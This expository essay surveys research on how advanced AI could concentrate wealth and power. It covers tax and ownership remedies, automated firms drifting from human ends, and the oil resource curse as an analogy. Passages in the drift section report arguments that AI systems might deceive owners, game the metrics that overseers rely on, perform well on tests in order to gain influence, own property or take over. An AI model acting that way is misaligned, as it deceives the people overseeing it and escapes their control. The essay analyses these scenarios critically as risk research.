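Each V measures how unevenly people receive that kind of income, calculated as the variance of their receipts after dividing each by the average. The overlap is positive when the people who receive a lot of one kind also receive a lot of another. For example, people who receive a lot of income from owning AI firms also tend to receive a lot from other capital.

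As an illustration with invented numbers, let V be 0.5 for labor and 10 for capital, and ignore software and overlap. If 60% of income goes to labor, inequality is 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 10, or about 1.8. If 5% goes to labor, it is about 9.0. Inequality rises fivefold even though each person's share of the capital stays the same.

Growiec and colleagues expect software's share of income to vanish along with labor's. Once an AI model has been trained, it can run on all the hardware available, whereas chips and robots have to be built one by one. When AI can do all essential tasks, hardware becomes the scarce input and its share approaches 100%. AI companies might still earn a great deal during the transition, and inequality might temporarily rise above its long-run level, because even fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. If some essential work always needed people, labor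 would remain the scarce input and inequality would eventually fall back toward its level before AI.

The prediction about software depends on competition. Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and they leave out monopoly power. A company with the only good model could charge a high price for it no matter how little copies cost to make, so profit would go to the owners of the model as well as the owners of the chips.

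### Ranking the remedies

The two leading proposals, universal basic income and universal basic capital, can have the same effect on income. In the numerical example, if a government takes half of all capital income and pays it out equally, everyone's capital income moves halfway to the average, and inequality falls from about 9.0 to 2.3. Inequality also falls to 2.3 if the government instead moves half of the capital itself into equal personal stakes. But under the tax, the same few people still own all the capital.

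Growiec and colleagues put universal basic capital first because it changes who owns capital as well as who receives the income. The table gives their findings for an economy in which AI does all essential work and remains under human control.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income after taxes and transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital, robots or compute, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Falls |
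| Sale of permits to build robots and compute, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Falls |
| Tax on energy or land, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Falls less, or less reliably |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Falls less, or less reliably |
| Tax on AI software or tokens, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | No lasting effect |

Capital stakes also grow automatically with the economy, while a basic income has to be raised repeatedly to keep up. A payment that started at 20% of average income and never increased would be worth about 1% of average income after 30 years of 10% growth. Owners would have a reason to lobby against raising it. Growiec and colleagues, like Autor and Thompson, would bar people from selling their stakes.

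Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and suppliers commonly charge by the token. In the position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale and argue that governments could enforce it through existing controls on compute. Growiec and colleagues, by contrast, rank token taxes last because they treat them as taxes on software, whose share of income is supposed to vanish. But the price of a token also pays for the chips that produce it, so a real token tax would fall partly on compute. The bottom row of the table is therefore probably too pessimistic.

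The choice between giving citizens income and giving them capital is largely a choice about how much control they have over the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, order the proposals by this control. With a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state is also a shareholder, which can vote on company decisions and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares and the votes themselves. The most extreme version would give each person a switch to shut down some piece of equipment, as a substitute for the power to strike. The order is not strict, since one large fund that used its votes aggressively might achieve more for citizens than millions of small shareholders.

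People with a basic income could buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to hand out capital anyway: many people would save too little or invest badly, widely held capital protects everyone from domination by a few owners, and a large fund can get better returns than small investors. They are not convinced that a basic income would be politically fragile, given how rich countries already treat the elderly.

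In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public fund through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares in the public interest and could block company decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales.

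At a 5% payout, a $7 trillion fund would yield $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Paying everyone $30,000 a year at the same rate would require a fund of about $200 trillion. The bill would therefore change who controls AI companies far more than it would change people's incomes, at least at first. Sanders expects the payments to grow with the companies. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance typical sovereign wealth funds, such as Norway's and Alaska's.

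### Who would pay a tax on capital

Albrecht argues that a capital tax would hurt the people it is supposed to help as long as they work for a living. When the government taxes capital, savers still require the same after-tax return, so people build fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn that return. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall.

Suppose capital earns 40% of income, machines never wear out, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is one, and savers require a 5% return after tax. With a 20% tax on capital income, machines must earn 6.25% before tax. The capital stock shrinks by 31%, and output and wages fall by 14%. Even if workers receive all of the tax revenue, they end up about 2% worse off. Albrecht adds that the capital stock shrinks more when machines can replace workers more easily. If all countries agreed to charge the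 same tax, owners could not avoid it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their capital instead of keeping it invested.

The calculation describes the long run and assumes that savers won't accept less than a fixed return. Investors who have already built a data center can't undo that decision when a government introduces a tax. People with neither wages nor capital have nothing to lose from the tax, so Albrecht's argument doesn't apply to them. Trammell and Patel focus mainly on that later stage. They accept that a capital tax would slow growth more than it does today, but think it would be worth it to anyone who wants to limit inequality. The practical danger is that a government that expected full automation too soon could tax capital too early and lower the wages that most people still depended on.

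Some taxes discourage saving less than others. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favor a tax on consumption while people remain the main consumers. At 5% interest, a saver can turn $100 into $105 in a year. If a tax adds 50% to all prices, the saver can buy $66.67 worth of goods now or $70 worth next year, which is still 5% more. A 50% tax on the interest would cut that gain to 2.5%.

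Taxing wages would not be enough. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a government can raise from wages, as a part of output, is

(labor share) ÷ (1 + ε × labor share),

where ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With ε = 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labor's share is 60%, but under 10% when labor's share is 10%. Total US tax revenue is now about 25% of output. To raise all of it from consumption would take a tax of about 37.5% on top of prices.

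A flat consumption tax has a different weakness. Owners who reinvest nearly everything pay little tax for a long time, and in the limit they still end up with all the capital. Trammell and Patel added this point after economists criticized their essay. This weakness matters if the aim is to keep economic power from becoming concentrated, though it may not if the aim is for everyone to consume well. Korinek and Lockwood also turn to capital taxes once a few owners have all they want to consume and reinvest the rest. In their simplest model, the best tax takes a share of capital each year equal to people's rate of impatience, about 4%. A higher tax would give people more now but slow the growth of what they could collect later.

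Taxing rent, such as a monopoly's excess profits or the value of unimproved land, avoids Albrecht's problem because investors would go ahead even without the rent. In practice, though, rent is hard to tell from a reward for risk, and land and other natural resources earn too little for now to offset much inequality. A one-time transfer of existing shares, as in the Sanders bill, also doesn't reduce the return on new machines if investors believe it will happen only once, but they might not believe that after seeing the government take half of a company.

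Capital can also move to other countries, and Trammell and Patel expect this to get easier. If an investor with equal amounts in two countries responds to a tax increase in one by reinvesting all profits in the other, the second country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after a little over eight years at a 5% return, or about seven months at a 100% return, which rapid automation might make possible. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, and a country that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries trying to punish it as a tax haven. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe would base companies' contributions to a public capital fund on their sales within the country, so companies couldn't avoid contributing by moving their machines.

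### Whether ownership would matter, and whether it would last

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter in such a rich economy. He argues that if robots can do every job, they can do so for everyone, and people whose material wants are all met have little need to own a robot. Thompson thinks Trammell and Patel are mostly worried about envy. He adds that if people still feel envy amid abundance, they will also still want the company and work of other people, which would create jobs.

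The first step of this argument has a gap, because robots that could supply everyone need not do so. People without wages or capital would have nothing to offer the owners in exchange, so even though prices would fall, they would starve unless someone gave them something. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital* against those who trust markets alone. The transfers needed could be small compared with the economy. If output per person grew twentyfold, a 5% tax paid out equally would give everyone as much as today's average output. So Thompson could be right about living standards, but only if someone with the power to make such transfers did so.

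Mowshowitz would be content with a very comfortable life while other people owned galaxies. Patel would not, and considers inequality on that scale hard to justify even if everyone were rich. Mowshowitz thinks the better reason to worry is that great wealth turns into political power. Transfers large enough to live on would not prevent that, and some of Trammell and Patel's other proposals might not either. For example, they suggest heavy inheritance taxes, but Mowshowitz expects advanced medicine to keep the very rich alive.

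Mowshowitz objects mainly to Trammell and Patel's assumptions. He agrees that their conclusion follows if governments and courts respect property claims of any size indefinitely, people remain the main owners of capital, and people keep control of their decisions in a world of far more capable machines. He sees no reason to expect any of this. For instance, if AI systems could own property, they might soon own most of it. Ben Thompson likewise finds it odd to imagine machines with such abilities still obeying the property laws of 2025.

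Trammell and Patel offer a reason ordinary people might keep some power. People the economy does not need may still be able to damage it seriously, and a political system might be designed to give them a say because of this, without putting everyone in danger. Trammell and Patel don't describe how such a system would work. Mowshowitz expects people to lose their usefulness in war along with their usefulness at work, which would leave them little to threaten anyone with.

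These doubts also apply to the remedies. Universal basic capital consists of property claims, and a basic income needs a government that can tax the owners of the machines and still wants to. Growiec and colleagues limit their comparison to cases where people avoid an AI takeover. If AI did take over, they write, it could set human incomes at any level, possibly zero.

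## The argument that automated firms drift from human ends

Several writers on AI risk expect firms run by AI systems to drift away from what people want, including the firms' owners, even if no AI ever rebels. These writers doubt the assumption, built into models of ownership, that whoever owns the machines decides what they do.

Writers who make this argument often conflate three claims, which can be illustrated by a family-owned battery company that an AI system manages. The first is misdirection, in which an agent pursues its stated goal in ways that its principal, the person or firm it acts for, does not want. The system might raise profits in ways the family would reject, such as deceiving customers. The second is selection for growth. Even if the system behaves perfectly, rivals that don't consult their owners might grow faster, until the family has to copy them or close. The third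 is AI ownership, in which the system might come to hold money itself and spend it on its own ends. Better-behaved AI would prevent misdirection but not selection for growth, and a law against AI ownership would prevent neither.

### Profit as a stand-in for what owners want

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning helps most with goals that people can measure quickly. For example, trial and error can show how to get someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether they should. In business, profit serves as a measure of usefulness to customers, which works as long as the easiest way to earn more is to make better products. Christiano expects that as systems get better at raising profit, they will eventually do so mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft.

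Owners would suffer too. Christiano distinguishes wealth on paper from effective control over resources. Investors might hold shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money, their advisers might merely persuade them that they had succeeded.

Companies have always had narrower goals than their shareholders, who can respond by voting out the board or selling their shares. But shareholders first have to know that something is wrong, and they learn this from accounts, surveys and regulators' reports. An AI system that has learned to improve those numbers can make them look good even when something is wrong. Christiano thinks people will cope for a while by fixing the measures, until the economy becomes too complex for them to do that without AI.

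An honest AI adviser would avoid this problem. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why people with truthful, superintelligent assistants would continue toward a disaster the assistants could foresee. The owner also would not need to follow every decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which people keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI.

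Christiano and Davidson disagree less than they seem to. Christiano forecasts what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. His later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), assumes that building such AI is somewhat harder than he expects, and it ends worse than he expects. So misdirection is mainly a technical question, and people can test part of it. For example, they could give an AI adviser the records of a company that reports excellent results while its owners are being cheated, and see whether the adviser reveals the cheating.

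### From one firm to a web of firms

Selection for growth can pull companies away from human ends without anyone being deceived. Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and the customer drives her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each change is profitable. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing without serving any purpose outside itself.

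Alexander also gives a good argument against this. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones had to sell to companies that sold to people, so every chain of customers should end with a person, as should every chain of shareholders. A closed loop, such as a steelmaker and a builder of mining robots that accept each other's products as payment, could form only by accident, because nobody would want to finance it. Drift could still occur, he suggests, if small mismatches added up over a long chain. If each of 100 links preserved 99% of the purpose of the one before, only 37% of the original purpose would survive. But that assumes nobody corrects the errors, and companies far up a chain lose revenue when the people at the end of it stop buying. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before a whole economy could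 form around it.

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a scenario in which competition, rather than an accident, causes the drift. Software that advises managers proves able to do their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, deal with each other faster than people can, and eventually need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls them a production web. They supply people with so many cheap goods that regulators looking for harm to consumers find none. By the time people realize that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

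Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks automating rather than being bypassed by the companies, but it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Reforming a single company would therefore achieve little, so Critch would reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

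However, the systems in Critch's stories also pursue the wrong objectives. The companies' real objectives are encoded in opaque networks of parameters, tuned for business success in the early days of the software. If every system faithfully served its shareholders, it would take into account their need to breathe. The story would then work only if all the owners wanted to slow down and none could risk doing it alone.

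Dan Hendrycks gave the most general version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, so rivalry between companies and between militaries will favor AI systems that take over human roles and gain power. Christiano applies similar reasoning to training. He argues that an AI system that seeks influence has a reason to do well on any test its developers set, so the tests might not weed it out. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice would reward them for seeming nice, even if they aren't.

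These arguments give the direction of selection but not its speed. If rivals grow by a factor of G, a firm whose growth rate is a fraction f of theirs grows by a factor of G^f. The table shows where firms that start out equal to their rivals stand once the rivals have grown 10,000-fold.

| Firm's growth rate, compared with rivals' | How much the firm has grown | Its size compared with a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
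| 95% | 6,310-fold | 63% |
| 90% | 3,981-fold | 40% |
| 75% | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

The first row shows owners who live on 5% of their profits and reinvest the rest. They fall somewhat behind their competitors but still become thousands of times richer, so supporting people is only a small handicap. The last row shows a company that grows half as fast because it waits for human approval. The case for selection therefore depends on how much human supervision slows a company down, which researchers can measure by running the same business with and without supervision.

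### Why economies serve people now

The economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is based on how the economy works today. Households buy about 70% of US output, and most of the income from producing it goes to workers. People can buy coffee because they are paid for their own work and because farmers, shippers and baristas make a living by supplying it, and none of this requires anyone to care about the coffee drinker.

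People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and their choice of employer. Kulveit and colleagues think unplanned influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it. Automation would weaken both kinds of influence. Workers would lose leverage and pay, and harmful industries could easily fill their jobs with AI.

Proponents of this argument expect several pressures to drive the drift. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to companies that don't. Investors prefer businesses that can copy their workforce instead of training it. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalents for AI. People stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to do without. This last pressure should show up early as falling enrollment and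 less company training in the occupations people think AI will take over next.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of spending and decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, though entertainment might still be nearly free. This happens because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive is no longer profitable.

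The argument overstates how much people's economic power depends on their labor being needed. Landlords have lived very well without working, and enslaved people had almost no say in economies that relied on their labor. Markets serve whoever has money, so people's economic power would depend on whether they could keep getting money without working.

Davidson thinks at least some people could keep power. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax the proceeds. Davidson agrees that this points to a severe concentration of wealth, but among people. On this view, the economic argument is a good explanation of how most people might lose power, but not of how everyone might.

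Proponents of this argument reply that income from property is less secure than it looks. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but if human labor no longer earned wages, a single expropriation or bad investment could leave them with nothing. People would depend more on the state to protect and tax property, while the state would depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues add that automated companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, so people could lose economic and political influence together.

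### Three firms that sell mostly to one another

Suppose a steelmaker, a robot builder and a power company have combined sales of $100 million. They pay $70 million to households as wages and dividends, and the households spend all of it on the firms' products. The firms spend the other $30 million on each other's steel, robots and power to expand. Payments to households then grow 2% a year, while the firms' purchases from each other grow 15%.

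| Year | Sales to households | Sales to one another | Households' share of sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $70 million | $30 million | 70% |
| 10 | $85 million | $121 million | 41% |
| 20 | $104 million | $491 million | 17% |
| 30 | $127 million | $1,986 million | 6% |

Households buy 81% more than they did at the start, so they have not become poorer, but they have undergone relative disempowerment. A firm that lost every household customer in year 30 would lose only 6% of its sales on average, and households' tastes have almost no effect on what the firms build.

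This drift is also a loss of control if shareholders can no longer make the firms pay out. If they can still order the firms to pay out half of their revenue, households will receive more than $1 billion a year, about 15 times what they started with, once the firms have retooled to make things people want. In that case, the firms' growth has served as savings for households. But if managers can ignore or outmaneuver the shareholders, or if any firm that pays out loses its market to firms that don't, people legally own the money but can't draw on it.

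National accounts already record households' share of spending. A fall in that share would not be enough to show drift, because countries that industrialize quickly also invest a large part of their output. Shareholders demanding higher payouts and not getting them would be stronger evidence.

### Who buys the output

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show why companies might automate everyone out of a job despite the common objection that nobody would be left to buy their products. In an example with invented numbers, ten identical firms each pay $1 million in wages, and the workers spend all of it, evenly across the ten firms. Any firm can replace its workers with AI for $600,000. A firm that does so saves $400,000 in wages and loses $100,000 in sales, its tenth of its former workers' spending, so it gains $300,000. If all ten firms automate, each saves $400,000 but loses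 $1 million in sales. Every firm can foresee this, but each still does better by automating, whatever the others do.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches a less fatalistic result by treating human teams as a fixed cost and AI as something firms pay for as they use it. A team is worth keeping when business is good, and business is good when other firms keep their teams. Mass automation and continued employment can therefore both be self-fulfilling. Confidence that other firms will keep their staff could be enough to preserve jobs, whereas it makes no difference in Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

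In the ten-firm example, the lost wages vanish. In a real economy, the AI supplier would receive $600,000 from each firm, and the owners would keep whatever the firms save. If the supplier and owners together spent as much as the workers used to, total sales would not fall. Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model leaves out this spending from capital income, though extensions include it. The model is therefore better evidence about a slump during a fast transition than about a permanent collapse.

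The objection about missing customers is correct that every sale needs a buyer, but the buyer does not have to be a household. Companies buy steel and robots from each other, and governments buy weapons. Human owners would presumably want to enjoy their wealth at some point, so an economy that expanded forever without serving people would need owners, possibly AI systems, who wanted expansion for its own sake.

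### AI systems as owners

Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual human–TAI economy", in which TAI (transformative AI) can do every valuable job better than people. Autonomous AI systems control the profits from their own services and spend them on chips and robots. Human managers might give them this control to gain market share, or the systems might take it. The systems could act as legal persons, sign contracts for a parent company, use people as fronts, or ignore the law. As long as they respect human property, humans and AI systems both accumulate capital.

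For the people of a country, the effect on income is the same as under foreign ownership, because the profits go to someone else. Growiec and colleagues expect the AI-owned share of capital to rise toward 100%, because the human economy grows more slowly. Inequality among people might even fall. If, for example, AI systems start with 1% of capital and their holdings grow 20% a year while human-owned capital grows 5% a year, the AI-owned share reaches half after about 34 years and 97% after 60. By then, people own nearly 19 times as much capital as at the start.

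The result depends on a gap in growth rates, and it is not obvious why one would exist. Growiec and colleagues imagine that the human side relies on human work, perhaps with AI as a tool. But people could hire equally capable AI to run their companies and earn the same returns. Davidson adds that competition between copies could push AI systems' wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them little to save, and that governments could tax anything they earned above that.

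Competition also gives companies no reason to let AI systems own property. An owner can let an AI system act without supervision and still keep the profits, and giving the profits away would not make the company faster. This is a serious problem for any account in which market pressure alone leads to AI systems owning property.

Automated firms could still drift from human ends through theft, through new laws or because people wanted them to. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematics research forever. Its influence would be limited to its share of the money, but it might reinvest more than people do. In Davidson's own attempt at the strongest case for disempowerment, people come to accept AI pursuing its own preferences, partly because this belief justifies what they already do for profit. Surveys could track that change in attitude, and registers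 of company ownership could show whether AI systems were acquiring assets.

A law could require every company to have a human owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) includes this rule in its proposal for "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps. An A-corp would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, like an ordinary corporation, but AI systems would run it. Delaware, by contrast, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. The human owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the law would recognize only actions that carried it. Courts could then trace any harmful action to an A-corp and its owner, and punish the AI systems in charge by taking away money and compute they need for their goals.

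A registered human owner would not necessarily control an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organized A-corps to run out of money, leaving those that pursue coherent goals. But they expect those goals to match the senior AI managers', which may differ from the owner's. This selection would make A-corps easier to punish but not more faithful to their owners. The rule would help owners much more if they could also withdraw profits and replace the managers at any time.

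Rules can also be hard to enforce. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing program that takes payment in cryptocurrency and gives a share of its earnings to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service it would have to pursue every driver and passenger. This problem affects rules about software more than rules about factories, because inspectors can find factories.

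*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a reason to share Mowshowitz's doubt that property claims would last. The paper models an AI that does not care about people. Such an AI would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from taking what they have, and its gains from trade would shrink to nothing as it stopped depending on them. It might leave them alone if it wanted nothing they had, but an AI with insatiable goals would want their land and energy. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the AI is indifferent to people, and an AI that cared about them, or stood to lose a lot in a conflict, could behave differently.

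Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument compare future owners to the British monarch. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that kings lost their power through force and the threat of it, rather than through a slow drift they failed to notice. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and later kings gave way with that in mind. If AI systems took power from owners in the same way, it would look much more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish from their scenario.

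### Whether people would have time to react

Davidson argues that people can study a gradual problem as it unfolds and fix it with the help of capable AI, so most of the work on it can wait. If all of humanity were losing out, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. The dozens of people who run the leading governments and AI companies could negotiate repeatedly, with truthful AI to advise them. Davidson guesses that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

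That guess depends on how many parties have to agree. Davidson's more pessimistic version has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular markets. The technology for honest advice exists, but too few people want it. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and companies sell it to them.

Slow progress in AI could still displace workers suddenly. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. But if the economy has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can make the machine-only firms cheaper and wipe out the human-only firms all at once. Economists could watch for that split by tracking whether new firms hire anyone.

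But AI might stall, as in one of Barr's scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

Some drift could begin before any company runs without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against autonomous agents. If such teams win business because they are faster, but their work reflects values their human members would not endorse, important work will drift from human values even while people are still involved in all of it. Researchers can test this now by giving the same assignments to people with and without AI, then comparing what clients will pay for the results and how far the workers endorse them.

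## What history says about rulers who do not need workers

Most remedies for lost wages depend on a government's willingness to share. One theory holds that governments look after people mainly because they need their work and taxes. If so, automation would remove the motive for sharing just as people came to depend on being helped. No government has ever done entirely without workers, but oil revenue has largely freed some from the need to tax their people.

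### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this theory to AI, starting with large companies. They imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee. At first, most firms would hire fewer graduates, then none, without firing anyone. Many would wait for a recession to lay off their remaining junior staff. As the systems improved, firms would replace middle managers and then senior ones, until only the top executives were left. Some boards might replace even those, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step. They accept that regulation, unions or clients who want personal contact could slow the process.

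Drago and Laine also argue that AI would let money buy more than it does now. Today a rich person cannot easily turn money into excellent work, because talent is rare, outsiders struggle to recognize it, and the most talented people often care about things other than money. AI talent could be copied, and anyone who could afford the chips could have it. People who started without money would lose the usual ways of rising, such as founding a company or making a discovery. Like Trammell and Patel, Drago and Laine therefore expect wealth from before AGI to decide who is on top.

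Drago and Laine think powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on revenue from AI companies would have less to gain from schools, hospitals and honest courts. It would resemble a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if the share from corporate taxes approached the share that oil supplies in oil-rich countries. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

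They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out.

However, people can threaten a ruler in ways that do not depend on their work. Drago and Laine cite the dictatorships of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, so neither ruler needed much from taxpayers. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to buy support through welfare spending.

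Qatar is an even harder case for the idea that people benefit when rulers need their work. Foreigners do most of the work there and have few rights. Qatari citizens, whose labor the economy could largely do without, receive free health care, free schooling and well-paid government jobs. But they have little say in how the country is run.

### What oil did to democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those whose oil exports were large relative to their economies tended to become less democratic. The comparison controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and each country's democracy score five years earlier. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were about 45% of output. Ross estimated that this level of dependence lowered a country's score by roughly 1.5 points on a scale from 0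 (least democratic) to 10. Mineral exports had a similar effect.

The loss was largest in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field yielding $10 billion a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Ross's most relevant finding for the argument about AI is that exports of food and other crops did not make countries less democratic. Food exporters scored slightly higher on democracy than otherwise similar countries. Farming employs many more people than oil for the same value of exports, which fits the theory that rulers listen to people whose work they need. But farming also sends less money straight to the government, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of needing workers from the effect of needing taxes.

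Oil states may also differ from other countries in ways that Ross's controls miss. A stricter test compares each country only with itself over time, so lasting features such as colonial history cannot affect the result. Ross reported in a footnote that oil's effect was not statistically significant in such a test. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of test central to their study, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence of a resource curse. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had suffered politically.

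Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Before then, oil had no clear harmful effect on democracy. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo counted countries as unharmed if they had become more democratic, even though countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy in the same period.

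Oil's estimated effect on democracy is moderate. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy over time within oil-producing countries after 1984. They think this understates the harm, because the model averages the effect across dictatorships, which oil keeps in power, and democracies, which they believe it mostly doesn't affect.

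Missing data also matters, because dictatorships publish fewer statistics and researchers usually drop any country and year with a gap, which leaves too many democracies in the sample. Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* filled the gaps with a range of plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, then repeated seven studies. Ross's 2001 result no longer held, but Andersen and Ross's did. The same problem weakens Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013), which pooled 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region. Of those studies, 27 had dropped incomplete observations.

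Some researchers still doubt that there is a general curse. *Refining the Oil Curse* examines countries that the 1973 price shock suddenly made dependent on oil, and finds little evidence of a systematic effect. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the effect is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The small emirates there distort the comparison because they are the ones that survived as separate states, and the effect disappears once Smith and Waldner correct for this. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers, became democracies around 2000.

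The best evidence for the resource curse comes from countries where oil income fell. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracks 36 countries whose output peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. As the theory predicts, government revenue fell, protests for democracy spread and elections became more competitive. But the recovery was partial. Before the peak, the producers that peaked after 1980 had been losing ground relative to countries that produced no oil, and afterwards they stopped losing ground but did not regain it.

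In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson find no consensus that the curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. This finding is much narrower than Drago and Laine's prediction, which is mainly about countries that are now democracies.

### From oil money to AI money

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to damage democracy when the profits moved from private companies to governments. AI profits now go mostly to private companies, as oil profits did in the 1950s. The comparison suggests that AI revenue would threaten democracy in the same way only once governments collected much of it. This is only partly reassuring, since the oil companies of that time had considerable political influence.

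Some proposed remedies could create the same problem. Senator Sanders's fund, for example, would give the US government a large income that did not depend on its citizens' work. Oil income helped rulers elsewhere to keep taxes low, reward supporters and ignore everyone else. Paying the money straight to citizens would reduce the danger, provided politicians could not easily stop the payments.

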